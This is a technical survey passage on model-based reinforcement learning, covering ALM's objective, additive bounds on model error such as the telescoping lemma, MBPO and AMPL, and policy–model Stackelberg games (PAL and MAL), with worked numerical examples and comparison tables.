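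They defend the second change by adding a large constant a to every reward r, which leaves the best policy unchanged if episodes never end early. The logarithm is then almost linear in r, since a·log((r+a)/a) is close to r. For example, this expression equals about 4.999 when a = 10,000 and r = 5. Omitting the logarithm is therefore equivalent to changing the weight of the agreement term.

This shows that the omission need not harm learning, but it doesn't restore the guarantee. Multiplying the shifted objective by *a* returns the rewards to their usual scale and gives the agreement term a weight of 10,000, whereas the policy's objective gives it a weight of 0.1. The policy's objective also leaves out the factor 1−γ on reward, which weakens the agreement term relative to reward by a further factor of 100 when γ is 0.99.

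The algorithm's design creates two further gaps. First, the theorem averages reward over real states, but ALM predicts reward from imagined representations, so the latent-space model can raise the objective by predicting representations with high estimated reward. Second, the classifier does not take the next state s' as input, so even a perfect classifier can only compare the model's predictions with the mixture of representations that might follow an action. A model that matches this mixture receives no penalty, although it would receive one under the theorem. Ni and colleagues prove that, in general, comparing a prediction with the encoding of the single next observation gives an upper bound on its mismatch with the whole distribution, and that the two are equal in deterministic environments. Most of ALM's test tasks are close to deterministic, so the second gap probably mattered little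 there.

### Related objectives since ALM

The closest methods from 2024 to 2026 keep parts of this design but bound something else. They all build on *Robust Predictable Control* (2021), which trains an encoder, a latent-space model and a policy on reward plus a bonus for representations that the model predicts well. *Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends the bonus to whole histories. It predicts the next representation and the next action from everything that came before, and rewards the agent when the predictions are good. The method aims for regular, repetitive movement that withstands disturbances.

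The objective is a lower bound on return plus a multiple of total correlation, a measure of how much information the parts of a trajectory carry about one another. Each bonus averages to minus a KL divergence, so the objective also can't exceed the real return. But it uses reward from real trajectories, whereas ALM's bound is meant to evaluate a policy from imagined ones, which is harder and more useful.

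*Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) comes nearest to a guarantee for all three components: the encoder, the model and the policy. It bounds the difference between a policy's return in the latent-space model and its real return, using the model's average errors on data from the previous policy. The bound holds only if no action's probability grows by a factor of 1/γ or more in one update. With γ = 0.99, that limits each increase to about 1%. The practical algorithm subtracts the model's errors from the estimated benefit of each action and uses the result to update all three components together. It discourages large policy changes but does not strictly prevent them.

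One experiment shows why the encoder should depend on the policy. An agent walks down one of two corridors. In the last cell, moving right is safe in both corridors, but moving up gives a high reward in one and is disastrous in the other. While the agent always moves right, the two final cells have the same value, and PPO, a standard model-free method, learned to represent them identically. PPO could then do no better than always moving right, which gives a return of about 4.8. The joint method represented the cells differently and reached a return of about 8.

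### How current agents divide their losses

The leading latent world-model agents of 2025 and 2026 have no single objective of this kind. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) uses DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 to represent two of its three model families. The table compares their designs with those of ALM and Dreamer 4 (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, 2025).

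| Agent | What trains the encoder and model | What trains the policy | Does the policy affect the model's loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALM | Predicted reward and Q-value, minus disagreement with the encoder | The same objective on imagined sequences | Yes |
| DreamerV3 | Reconstructing observations, predicting reward, matching predicted to encoded representations | Return in the model | Not directly |
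| TD-MPC2 | Predicting reward, value and the next representation | Q-values in latent space | Through the values |
| Dreamer 4 | Reconstructing video, then predicting its encoded form | Return in the frozen model | No |

In Dreamer-type agents, the separation between model training and policy training is deliberate. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) describes the usual mechanism, in which the policy and critic receive the model's features, but their losses on imagined trajectories send no gradient back to the model. The policy still influences the model through the data it collects.

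TD-MPC2 is closer to ALM. *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) lists the losses of the TD-MPC family, which include a penalty for the distance between the predicted next representation and the output of a slowly updated encoder. This penalty has much the same function as ALM's agreement term. However, the designers choose the weights of the separate losses, and no theorem links the weighted sum to real return. *DiffTORI* (2024) calls them surrogate losses and cites the earlier version, TD-MPC, as an example of objective mismatch.

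Dreamer 4 goes furthest toward training the representation, model and policy separately. It first trains a tokenizer that compresses video into representations, then freezes it. A transformer learns to predict those representations from past ones and actions. The agent then learns to imitate recorded actions and predict rewards. Finally, reinforcement learning in imagination updates only the small networks for the policy and its value estimates. The architecture also stops the task description from influencing predictions about the world, so only actions can change the predicted future. Hafner and colleagues consider this crucial for avoiding confusion about cause and effect. ALM's objective, by contrast, lets the task shape the model's predictions.

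The separation lets a model learn from video with no rewards and few action labels, because the model doesn't depend on one task's reward. Obtaining diamonds in the game Minecraft takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and Dreamer 4 was the first agent to do it purely from recorded data. Updating the whole transformer during reinforcement learning improved results slightly, but it took more computation and required keeping the prediction losses to preserve what the model had learned.

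Dreamer 4 does include a term one would expect from the variational approach. It penalises the policy for departing from a frozen copy that imitates the recorded behaviour, with a hand-chosen weight of 0.3. Ghugare and colleagues derive a penalty of the same form when they adapt their bound to learning from a fixed dataset, but in their version the bound determines the weight.

Newer variants are also dropping image reconstruction. *Dreamer-CDP* (2026) predicts the next representation instead, which brings its model loss closer to ALM's agreement term but keeps the policy's loss separate. Ni and colleagues' results suggest that ALM keeps much of its benefit when the losses are separated in this way. They reduced ALM to a model-free agent with one latent-prediction loss, and this agent matched or beat the original on every robot task they tried except the humanoid.

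## How do bounds on model error make the model depend on the policy?

MnM and ALM bound the logarithm of return. A simpler approach keeps the return itself and subtracts an allowance for the model's mistakes:

J(π,p) ≥ J(π,q) − (an upper bound on |J(π,p) − J(π,q)|).

The simulation lemma bounds the difference between a policy's return in the model and its real return. Some versions of the bound use the model's error averaged over the states and actions the policy visits, so a model trained to reduce the bound must be accurate wherever the current policy goes.

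### Where the policy's visits enter

Let V(s) be the expected return of π in the model, starting from state s. Suppose that π acts in the real environment for t steps and in the model from then on, and let W_t be the expected return of this hybrid. W₀ is J(π,q), and W_t approaches J(π,p) as t grows. Moving from W_t to W_t₊₁ changes one simulated transition into a real one, so

W_t − W_t₊₁ = γᵗ⁺¹·E[G(s_t,a_t)], where G(s,a) = E_q[V(s')] − E_p[V(s')].

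The states and actions in this average come from running π in the real environment. Adding up the differences over all t gives

J(π,q) − J(π,p) = γ/(1−γ) · E_π[G(s,a)],

where E_π averages over the policy's real visits, with later visits discounted. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Framework for Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantees*, call this the telescoping lemma. It is an equality, and the policy's state distribution is already in it.

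If rewards lie between 0 and 1, V varies by at most 1/(1−γ), so G is at most the total variation distance between p and q divided by 1−γ. Therefore

|J(π,p) − J(π,q)| ≤ γ/(1−γ)² · E_π[total variation distance].

This is the simulation lemma with an average in place of δ. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most √(KL/2), so the lemma also gives a bound in terms of the KL divergence from p to q, which maximum likelihood reduces.

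The additive bound has no logarithm, so it does not make the agent risk-averse. With an exact model, it equals the true return, which is 8.4 for the crossing, while MnM's simple bound gives 7.25. A valid bound never exceeds the true return, so the exact model is the best one for this kind of bound, whereas MnM's best model is optimistic.

E_π depends on real visits by the policy being evaluated, so measuring it directly would require new real data after every policy update.

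### Using data from an earlier policy

Luo and colleagues measure the model's error on states that a reference policy visited, and claim the bound only for policies close to that one. Write κ for γ/(1−γ), ε₁ for the average size of G on the reference policy's states, ε_max for its largest size in any state, and δ for the permitted distance between the policies. One version of their allowance is

κ·ε₁ + κ²·δ·ε_max.

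They describe the second term as minor because δ can be small, but δ has to be very small for this to hold. With γ = 0.99, κ is 99, so the second term exceeds the first unless δ is below about 0.01, and δ must be even smaller if the worst error is much larger than the average.

Maximising the bound guarantees that real return never falls from one round to the next, provided that the model class contains the true dynamics and the algorithm solves each maximisation exactly. In each round, the algorithm picks the policy and model that together maximise the bound. It could pick the old policy and the true dynamics, for which the model error is zero and the bound equals the old policy's real return. The new pair's bound must therefore be at least that high, and the new policy's real return is at least as high as the new pair's bound.

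Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, do not restrict the policy but subtract more as it changes. For rewards of at most 1, the allowance behind their method, MBPO, is

2γ(ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1−γ)² + 4ε_π/(1−γ),

where ε_m is the model's average error on the old policy's data and ε_π is the largest total variation distance between the two policies' action choices. The proof compares both returns with the old policy's real return, so it charges for the policy change even when the model is perfect. With γ = 0.99, ε_m = 0 and ε_π = 0.01, the allowance is 400, although no return can exceed 100 and the true gap is zero. Luo and colleagues' allowance vanishes in that case.

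MBPO reduces its reliance on the model by starting simulated trajectories from recorded real states and running them for only k steps. Janner and colleagues' initial bound is highest at k = 0, where the model is not used at all. This bound assumes that the model's error grows with policy change at a fixed, pessimistic rate. They measured slower growth for models trained on more data, so they derived a second bound that uses the model's error under the new policy. In this version, the first simulated step reduces the allowance exactly when that error is smaller than the policy change, ε_π.

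*Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) proves a bound of the same form on a subset of the states, and limits the length of each simulated trajectory to keep it within that subset. Deep SPI's bound for learned representations, described above, is of the same kind.

Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Model-based Policy Optimization with Unsupervised Model Adaptation*, split the allowance differently. They subtract the model's error on recorded data, the change in the states the policy really visits, and the mismatch between recorded and simulated state–action pairs. The current policy affects the model through the last term, because that policy generates the simulated pairs.

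Their method, AMPO, reduces the mismatch inside the model's neural network. It treats the first few layers as a feature extractor and trains them to give real and simulated state–action pairs similar distributions of features. It measures the difference between these distributions with the Wasserstein-1 distance, which is roughly the average distance that mass in one distribution must move to turn it into the other. The theorem, though, concerns the state–action pairs themselves. Because a network can give very different states the same features, the training loss can fall while the term in the bound stays the same.

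### Reweighting recorded data

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Framework for Alternating Offline Model Training and Policy Learning*, work on offline reinforcement learning, where the agent has a fixed dataset and cannot collect more. Their method, AMPL, makes the recorded data stand in for the new policy's visits by giving each record a weight:

ω(s,a) = (how often π visits s,a) / (how often the data contain s,a).

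An average over the policy's visits is then a weighted average over the data:

E_π[KL(p‖q)] = E_data[ω(s,a)·KL(p‖q)].

As in ordinary maximum likelihood, the model affects only the log q part of the divergence. For a fixed policy, minimising the weighted divergence is therefore the same as minimising

−E_data[ω(s,a)·log q(s'|s,a)],

which is maximum likelihood with a weight on each record.

The full bound also covers the policy. Its divergence compares pairs of next state and next action from the recorded behaviour with pairs from the model and new policy. This adds the divergence between the recorded and new policies' action choices, which can only increase the allowance, so the bound stays valid. The extra term discourages the policy from leaving the recorded behaviour and does not affect the model's update.

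In a simple example, an agent must cross one of two bridges. The north bridge holds with probability 0.9, and crossing it gives a reward of 5. The south bridge holds with probability 0.6, and crossing it gives a reward of 10. A failed crossing gives no reward. The policy that collected the data took the north bridge 80% of the time, while the new policy takes the south bridge 80% of the time. To match the new policy, records from the north bridge get a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and records from the south bridge get 0.8/0.2 = 4. The model is too limited to tell the bridges apart, so it must give both the same probability of holding, either 0.9 or 0.6.

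| Model's probability for both bridges | Average KL on the data | Average KL after weighting | New policy's return in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.062 | 0.249 | 8.1 |
| 0.6 | 0.181 | 0.045 | 5.4 |

Ordinary maximum likelihood selects 0.9, because most of the data come from the north bridge. The weighted loss selects 0.6. The new policy's real return is 5.7, and the estimate is off by 0.3 with the weighted choice and by 2.4 with the unweighted one. A model that could represent both bridges could fit both, and with enough data the weights would not change it.

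Reweighting 100 records in these proportions gives an average only about as reliable as an unweighted one from 31 records, because 20 of the 100 receive most of the weight. If the data contained no south crossings, their weight would be infinite and the bound would give no information about the new policy.

The agent also has to estimate the weights, since it doesn't know how often the new policy would really visit each state. Yang and colleagues use a balance condition: every visit to a state is either the start of a trajectory or the result of an earlier visit. Multiplying this condition by a test function and averaging gives an equation that needs only samples. With the policy's action values in the model, Q, as the test function, it reads

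E_data[ω(s,a)·Q(s,a)] = γ·E_data[ω(s,a)·Q(s',a')] + (1−γ)·E_start[Q(s₀,a₀)],

where the new policy chooses a' and a₀. A network for ω trains to reduce the squared difference between the two sides, using a slowly updated copy of itself on the right.

For finite problems, Yang and colleagues prove that repeatedly applying the underlying balance condition converges to the true weights if the new policy is close enough to the one that generated the data. The equation they use in practice is much weaker, because it is a single equation for a whole table of weights and many wrong sets of weights also satisfy it. They acknowledge that searching for the test function that gives the largest imbalance would be better in theory, but such searches were unstable in their experiments.

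Wei and colleagues describe two related methods for agents that keep collecting data. PDML gives more weight to records from past policies that resemble the current one. TOM derives its weights from a lower bound on the log of expected return, so it combines the kind of bound MnM uses with a weighted likelihood loss.

### Fitting only what the policy update needs

A weighted likelihood loss still trains the model to predict every detail of the states it emphasises. Many algorithms improve a policy by following its policy gradient, the direction of change in the policy's parameters that raises return fastest. *Policy-Aware Model Learning for Policy Gradient Methods* (Abachi, Ghavamzadeh and Farahmand, 2020) requires a model used only for this purpose to get just that direction right.

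For dynamics m, which can be the real dynamics p or the model q, define

g(m) = the sum over t of γᵗ·E_m[Σ_a ∇π(a|s_t)·Q(s_t,a)].

Here ∇π(a|s) is the rate at which the probability of action a changes with the policy's parameters, and Q is the real long-run value of each action. Policy-aware model learning (PAML) trains the model to minimise the length of g(p) − g(q). A separate critic estimates Q from real transitions only, so the model affects the gradient only through the states it generates. If every action in some state is equally good, that state contributes nothing to g, and PAML does not penalise the model for errors in how often the policy visits it.

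PAML's loss depends on the policy through the states it visits, its value function and its gradient, so a model that suits one policy may not suit the next. The loss does not bound return, because two models can give the same gradient and very different returns. Abachi and colleagues prove that a small total variation error in the model gives an accurate policy gradient, and that the gradient error limits how far the final policy can fall short of the best one in its class. In finite problems, PAML outperformed conventional model learning when the model had limited capacity.

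GAMPS, another method in Wei and colleagues' survey, instead takes states from recorded data and values from the model. Its bound on the gradient's error leads back to a likelihood loss that puts more weight where the policy gradient is large.

Vemula, Song and colleagues (2023), in *The Virtues of Laziness in Model-based RL*, start from the gap between the current policy π and a better comparison policy π*, such as an expert. They state the result for a quantity to be minimised; in terms of reward, it is

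(1−γ)·[J(π*,p) − J(π,p)] = E_π*[A(s,a)] + γ·E_π[G(s,a)] − γ·E_π*[G(s,a)].

A(s,a) is the advantage of action a in the model, or how much better it is to take a once and then follow π than to follow π throughout. G is the one-step error from the telescoping lemma. The first term is small if no action has a large advantage in the states the expert visits, so the agent doesn't have to find the best policy in the model, which can take computation exponential in the horizon. The other terms use only the current policy's values in the model, which the agent can calculate. The standard decomposition also uses the expert's values in the model, which are unknown.

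The resulting model loss compares the value of each recorded next state with the average value that the model predicts. Vemula and colleagues illustrate this with two models, one that is right only about a single crucial decision and one that is right about everything else. Maximum likelihood favors the second because it makes fewer errors, while the value loss favors the first. An experiment on a small decision tree gave the same result.

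When outcomes are random, the loss can favour an optimistic model, because it takes the absolute difference between the value the model predicts and the value of each single recorded outcome. Suppose a crossing is worth 10 with probability 0.8 and 2 otherwise, so its average value is 8.4. A model that predicts this average has an average loss of 2.56, while a model in which the crossing always succeeds has an average loss of 1.6. Vemula and colleagues write that the error falls to zero if the model class contains the true dynamics, but for the loss as they define it, this is true only when the next state's value is predictable.

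The guarantee is also relative to the comparison policy, so it gives no lower bound on return itself. It requires exploration data that cover the states the expert visits. If the expert visits some state ten times as often as the data do, model errors there can count ten times as much. Vemula and colleagues tested the value loss only on a finite problem and a linear system, because that loss requires evaluating the policy in the model at each round. In their robot experiments, they still trained the model by maximum likelihood and changed only how they trained the policy.

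### Dropping or rescaling the error term

None of the four additive bounds survives intact in the algorithm built on it.

| Method | Where the bound measures model error | How the bound handles policy change | What the algorithm leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | States from a reference policy | Holds only within a fixed distance | The distance limit, and the model's share in maximising return |
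| Janner and colleagues | The old policy's data | Subtracts more as the policy changes, even with an exact model | The whole allowance; short simulated trajectories take its place |
| Shen and colleagues | Recorded data | Subtracts changes in real visits and the mismatch with simulated data | The term for real visits, and the model's share in maximising return |
| Yang and colleagues | Recorded data, weighted by the new policy's visits | Penalises departures from recorded actions | The theoretical constant, the square root, and the weights in the policy's penalty |

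The main reason is that the constants are enormous. For rewards between 0 and 1, Yang and colleagues' bound multiplies the square root of the weighted divergence by γ/(√2·(1−γ)²), in the units used here. With γ = 0.99, that is about 7,000. An average divergence of just 0.0002 then cancels the highest possible return. A policy trained on the exact bound would do little except stay near the data. (The constant is right for rewards that cannot be negative. The theorem also allows rewards down to −r_max, for which it should be twice as large, but AMPL rescales rewards to between roughly 0 and 1.)

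When the constant becomes a setting to tune, the objective can overstate return. In the bridge example, with the model that gives both bridges a probability of 0.9, the new policy's return in the model is 8.1. The model's average total variation error over the policy's visits is 0.24, and all of that error is on the south bridge, where payoffs range over 10. The correct allowance is therefore 10 × 0.24 = 2.4, which lowers the estimate to 5.7, the true return. With a multiplier of 1 instead of 10, the estimate is 7.86. If a ferry always paid 7, an agent using the correct bound would take it, but an agent using the weaker penalty would choose the bridges and earn 1.3 less on average. Too small a multiplier would also make an upper bound on cost too low, because the allowance is added to the model's estimate of cost.

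AMPL also replaces the KL divergence in the policy's objective with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which a classifier can estimate more stably. This weakens the penalty where it matters most, when the model is badly wrong, because the Jensen–Shannon divergence never exceeds log 2 (about 0.69), whereas the KL divergence has no upper limit.

In SLBO, Luo and colleagues' practical algorithm, the model is trained only to predict, and the policy affects it only through the data. They found that also training the model to raise the return could make training unstable. These simplifications remove the proof of improvement, but the loss still follows the theory in using the size of the prediction error rather than its square. The squared version did significantly worse on four of five tasks.

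An algorithm can also be cautious without subtracting a penalty for model error. Janner and colleagues found that returns in the model closely tracked real returns on a hopping task and tended to underestimate them in their other environments. Short simulated trajectories give a policy few chances to exploit model errors, although the objective doesn't guarantee this.

Some form of penalty seems essential when training on offline data. When Yang and colleagues removed the penalty from the policy's objective, the average score fell from 83.8 to 16.6. But the variant closest to the theorem, which restores the weighted KL divergence, scored only 10.2. They attribute this low score to the difficulty of estimating that divergence.

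## What does treating the policy and the model as players in a game add?

Under the additive bounds, the best model depends on the policy, and the best policy depends on the model. Rajeswaran and colleagues describe this as a game between a policy player and a model player. Unlike a bound, the game raises the questions of where the two players will settle and which should be updated faster.

### The game and its equilibrium

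The policy player chooses π to maximise J(π,q), the expected return of π in the model. The model player chooses q to minimise ℓ(q,π), the KL divergence from p to q averaged over the states and actions that π visits in the real environment. The game is general-sum, meaning that one player's gain need not be the other's loss. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only its own choice.

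The main theorem covers pairs that are close to equilibrium. Suppose that the average KL divergence is at most ε_model at every time step of the policy's real trajectories, and that no policy beats π by more than ε_plan in the model. Let π* be the best policy in the real environment, and let rewards be between 0 and 1. Then

J(π*,p) − J(π,p) ≤ 2γ√ε_model/(1−γ)² + ε_plan + 2D/(1−γ),

where D is the total variation distance between the states and actions that π* visits in reality and those that it visits in the model. The proof splits the gap into three parts:

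[J(π,q) − J(π,p)] + [J(π*,q) − J(π,q)] + [J(π*,p) − J(π*,q)].

The first part is the amount by which the model overestimates the performance of the current policy, π. The model trains on the states π visits, so more data and a more flexible model reduce this part. The second is the planning error, which more computation reduces. The third is the amount by which the model underestimates the performance of the best policy, π*. Data from π may never reduce this part, because π* may visit states that π does not. Rajeswaran and colleagues regard this exploration term as unavoidable for any method that seeks the best policy overall, and note that model-free methods have a similar one.

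The agent cannot compute the whole bound because it doesn't know π*. But the first part alone gives a lower bound on return, J(π,q) − 2γ√ε_model/(1−γ)². This is an additive bound like those already described, and it is just as loose.

### A poor equilibrium

Suppose a delivery robot can take a road or a tunnel. The road always gives a reward of 5. The tunnel gives 10 when it is open and 0 when it is closed, and it is open 90% of the time, so its average reward is 9. After a few unlucky early trips, the model estimates the chance that the tunnel is open at 0.3. It therefore predicts an average reward of 3 for the tunnel, and the robot takes the road.

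This pair is an exact equilibrium. The model predicts the road perfectly, so its error is zero everywhere the policy goes, and the road is the best route in the model. The robot earns 5 but could earn 9. In the proof's decomposition, the first part is 0, the second is 3 − 5 = −2, and the third is 9 − 3 = 6. They sum to the loss of 4, and only the third, the exploration term, is positive.

If the model instead overrated the tunnel, the robot would drive through it and collect data that correct the error. The errors that last are therefore the ones that make untried routes look bad. *Reward-Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Linear Stochastic Bandits* (2020) derives this as a general bias of maximum likelihood towards models with smaller reward, building on work by Borkar and Varaiya in 1979.

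Control engineers call this difficulty the closed-loop identification problem. *Augmented RBMLE-UCB Approach for Adaptive Control of Linear Quadratic Systems* (2022) describes it for a system whose next state is A·x + B·u plus noise, where x is the state and u the control. Once the controller converges to u = K·x, the data determine only the sum A + B·K. With K = −0.6, for example, a system with A = 1 and B = 1 behaves exactly like one with A = 1.6 and B = 2, but the two behave differently under any other K.

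One remedy is to train the model to maximise its log-likelihood plus a small multiple of the best return achievable in it. If the model trains only on data from the road, which carry no information about the tunnel, any positive multiple favours a model in which the tunnel is open, so the robot tries the tunnel. *Optimistic World Models* gives the conditions under which this works for finite problems. The multiple must shrink to zero as data accumulate, but more slowly than 1/t after t observations. The model therefore trains partly on return, unlike the model player in Rajeswaran and colleagues' game.

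The other remedy is to collect exploration data. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, take half of each round's data from the current policy and half from a fixed source, such as a human expert. They refit the model to everything collected so far and then find a good policy for the new model. Their guarantee compares the best policy found with any chosen policy π'. Apart from planning error, the shortfall is at most

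c · γ·(range of costs)/(1−γ)² · (model error),

where c is the largest factor by which π' visits any state and action more often than the exploration data do. If a quarter of the robot's exploration trips use the tunnel, c is 4 for the policy that always takes the tunnel.

The even split matters when no available model is exactly right. If exploration data were only a small fraction, the best-fitting model could fit them poorly in exchange for lower error on the policy's own data. Ross and Bagnell tested the method on a simulated helicopter that had to hover and to fly circles with its nose pointing inwards. The method outperformed models fitted once to a fixed batch, with each of the three exploration sources tested. An earlier method that used expert data only in the first round improved at first and then plateaued.

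### Simultaneous updates

The simplest way to play the game is for both players to update at once. In gradient descent–ascent (GDA), each takes a small step while treating the other as fixed:

π_new = π + α·∇J(π,q), where the gradient is with respect to π,

q_new = q − β·∇ℓ(q,π), where the gradient is with respect to q.

This wastes data, because a newly trained model could support many policy steps before the agent needs to act in the real environment again. In best response (BR), each player instead optimises fully against the other's previous choice. This uses the data more thoroughly, but the new policy may visit states the model has never trained on, and the new model fits the policy that has just been replaced.

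A second example shows how full best responses can cycle. An agent spends each day at one of two sites. The solar site gives a reward of 10 on a dry day, and 40% of its days are dry. The water site gives a reward of 8 on a rainy day, and 40% of its days are rainy. The average daily reward is therefore 4 at the solar site and 3.2 at the water site. The model is too simple to represent the sites separately, so it uses a single probability of rain, r, for both.

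Fitting the model to data from the solar site alone gives r = 0.6. The model then predicts a value of 4 for the solar site and 4.8 for the water site, so the agent moves to the water site. Data from there lower r to 0.4, which raises the solar site's predicted value to 6 and lowers the water site's to 3.2. The agent moves back, and the cycle repeats indefinitely.

The cycle disappears if the policy changes slowly and the model refits after every change. Let x be the share of days at the solar site, so the fitted chance of rain is r = 0.4 + 0.2x. The two sites look equally good when r is 0.556, which happens at x = 0.78. Below that share, the solar site looks better and x rises, while above it x falls. The agent therefore settles at x = 0.78 and earns 3.82 a day, out of a possible 4.

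### The leader's gradient

A Stackelberg game imposes an order of play. The leader chooses first, knowing that the follower will respond with whatever is best for the follower. Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019), in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, derive the gradient that a leader should follow. Let the leader choose x to minimise f(x,y), and the follower choose y to minimise g(x,y). At the follower's best response y*(x), the slope of g in y is zero:

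∂g/∂y = 0.

This must remain true as x changes, so differentiating it with respect to x gives

∂²g/∂x∂y + (∂²g/∂y²)·(dy*/dx) = 0, and hence dy*/dx = −(∂²g/∂y²)⁻¹·∂²g/∂x∂y.

The leader's total gradient is therefore

df/dx = ∂f/∂x + (∂f/∂y)·(dy*/dx).

The first term is the ordinary gradient with the follower held fixed. The second, the implicit term, accounts for how the leader's choice affects its own result through the follower's response. The formula applies only if the follower is close to its best response, so the follower has to learn much faster than the leader. In experiments with generative adversarial networks, Fiez and colleagues found that this update removed the cycling that simultaneous gradients produced. Their guarantee that training settles only at Stackelberg equilibria holds for zero-sum games, but the policy–model game is general-sum.

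The implicit term is not always helpful in reality. In the weather example, let the policy lead. Its return in the fitted model is

x·10(1−r) + (1−x)·8r, with r = 0.4 + 0.2x.

With the model held fixed, the policy stops at x = 0.78. The total gradient takes it to x = 0.61, because extra days at the water site lower the fitted chance of rain and make the solar site look better. Return in the model rises from 4.44 to 4.54, but real return falls from 3.82 to 3.69. The policy exploits the way its own data distort the model. This can't happen if the model is flexible enough to be exact wherever the policy goes, since return in the fitted model then equals real return.

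### Policy As Leader and Model As Leader

Either player can lead, and Rajeswaran and colleagues build a family of algorithms on each choice.

In Policy As Leader (PAL), the policy maximises J(π,q), where q is the best model for that policy's own visits. Each round goes as follows:

1. The current policy collects a small amount of real data.
2. The model trains thoroughly on recent data. On most tasks it keeps only the latest 2,500 transitions, so that it fits the current policy.
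3. The policy takes about four cautious steps in the new model.

In Model As Leader (MAL), the model minimises its prediction error on the visits of whichever policy is best in that model. The speeds are reversed:

1. The policy trains for about 25 steps in the current model, which brings it close to the best policy there.
2. The new policy collects a larger batch of real data.
3. The model trains briefly on all the data collected since the start, so no single batch can change it much.

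The practical versions of both drop the implicit term. Rajeswaran and colleagues justify this shortcut by its success in other two-level problems, including generative adversarial networks. The exact term would also be hard to estimate. For PAL, it depends on how the policy's real visits would change and requires inverting a matrix with a row for every model parameter. Without the term, only the order of the updates and their relative speeds remain from the Stackelberg game.

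The choice of leader also changes what counts as a solution. In the tunnel example, the poor equilibrium does not solve PAL's exact problem, because if the policy took the tunnel, the model would be fitted to the tunnel and predict a return of 9. But the robot can discover this only by driving through it, and the practical gradient relies on the current model, in which the tunnel looks bad. For MAL, the poor equilibrium is a perfect solution, since the leader's prediction error is already zero. Rajeswaran and colleagues recommend the leader's loss as a measure of progress, but in MAL it can reach its minimum while the policy is far from optimal. Murphy therefore says that this approach reaches the best policy only if the model is powerful enough and the policy explores widely enough.

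In both families, the model is still likelihood-trained. It minimises the squared error of its one-step predictions, which is equivalent to maximum likelihood for predictions with Gaussian noise of fixed size. The policy affects the model through the data it collects, and return never enters the model's loss. Even the exact form of MAL would not train the model for high return. Its implicit term would reward a model of limited capacity for steering the policy towards places that are easy to predict. (A model player could also have the opposite aim to the policy and minimise its return, which leads to pessimistic estimates.)

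In *Control-Oriented Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Differentiation*, Nikishin, Abachi and colleagues (2021) make the model the leader and train it to maximise the real return of the agent that trains in it. The model affects that return only through the agent's response, so the implicit term is the entire gradient and cannot be dropped. They simplified the term by replacing its inverse matrix with the identity, and saw no benefit from keeping the inverse. With a very small model on the cartpole task, their agent achieved a higher return than an agent using a likelihood-trained model, even though their model's predictions had a larger squared error than those of a randomly initialised network.

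In *Stackelberg Batch Policy Learning*, Zhou and Qu (2023) keep the total gradient, with the policy as leader, to learn from a fixed dataset. But their follower is an estimate of action values, so the game has no dynamics model.

### Experiments with the four update schemes

Rajeswaran and colleagues compared GDA, BR, PAL and MAL on four simulated robot tasks: a three-fingered claw turning a faucet, a four-legged robot turning to face a given direction, a seven-joint arm reaching for a point, and a 24-joint hand pointing a pen. The goal changed at random in every episode. All four schemes used the same kind of policy update and an ensemble of models (several networks trained on the same task). They averaged the results over five runs.

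| Scheme | Policy update in each round | Model update in each round | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDA | Small step in the old model | Small step | Nearly 100% success in the end, but slow and erratic |
| BR | Full optimisation in the old model | Full refit to the previous policy's data | No consistent progress |
| PAL | A few cautious steps in the new model | Thorough refit to recent data | Fast, almost steady improvement |
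| MAL | Near-full optimisation in the current model | Brief training on all past data | Almost steady improvement, slower than PAL |

On the claw and the four-legged robot, the comparison also included SAC, a leading model-free method at the time. SAC solved both tasks but needed about as much data as GDA. These results support the claim that one player should move slowly while the other catches up. They are weaker evidence for the Stackelberg theory, because the algorithms omit the term that distinguishes a leader from a player that simply learns slowly. The paper describes a search for good settings for PAL and MAL, but none for GDA and BR.

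On three standard benchmarks (balancing a pendulum, hopping on one leg and walking on four), PAL and MAL needed much less data than earlier methods. PAL was nearly twice as data-efficient as MBPO on the pendulum and the hopper, and about ten times as data-efficient as the other baselines. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the baseline curves came from Janner and colleagues' paper, and PAL and MAL also observed the velocity of the robot's centre of mass on the two locomotion tasks.

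Two further tests changed the arm task partway through training. When the forearm's length changed after 10,000 samples, PAL recovered faster, because it soon discarded data from the old arm while MAL kept training on it. When the goals moved to a different region after 8,000 samples, MAL adapted faster. Its model had trained on data from many policies and was accurate over a wider area, so the policy could retrain in it immediately. PAL changes its policy only gradually. Each test used one task and one kind of change.

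Rajeswaran and colleagues also used the claw task to check long predictions. They ran the same policy in the model and in the environment and compared the faucet's angle over time. After training, the error many steps ahead was only about 0.1 radians, or 6 degrees. It was smaller when the policy reacted to the model's own predictions than when the model replayed actions recorded in the environment. They conclude that the policy keeps to regions where the model is accurate. Another possible explanation is feedback, since a competent policy turns the faucet to the same target in the model and in the environment, which cancels earlier errors. PAL's model was more accurate early in training, but MAL's was more accurate at the end.

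### Keeping the model current

Several robot-learning systems from 2026 apply the data-collection side of this game to large video models. *WoVR* (2026) comes close to Model As Leader. It trains a policy inside a fixed model, collects a limited number of trials with the improved policy, refines the model on them and repeats, with far fewer model updates than is usual in model-based reinforcement learning. *VLAW* (2026) also fine-tunes its model on real trials, including failures, because models trained mostly on successful demonstrations tend to be over-optimistic. It mixes in the original dataset to prevent overfitting, much as Ross and Bagnell keep exploration data in every round. *Rollback* (2026) gives an example of how a fixed model can be exploited. If the model predicts that a block stays upright when it should topple, the search for good actions can label a failure as a success.

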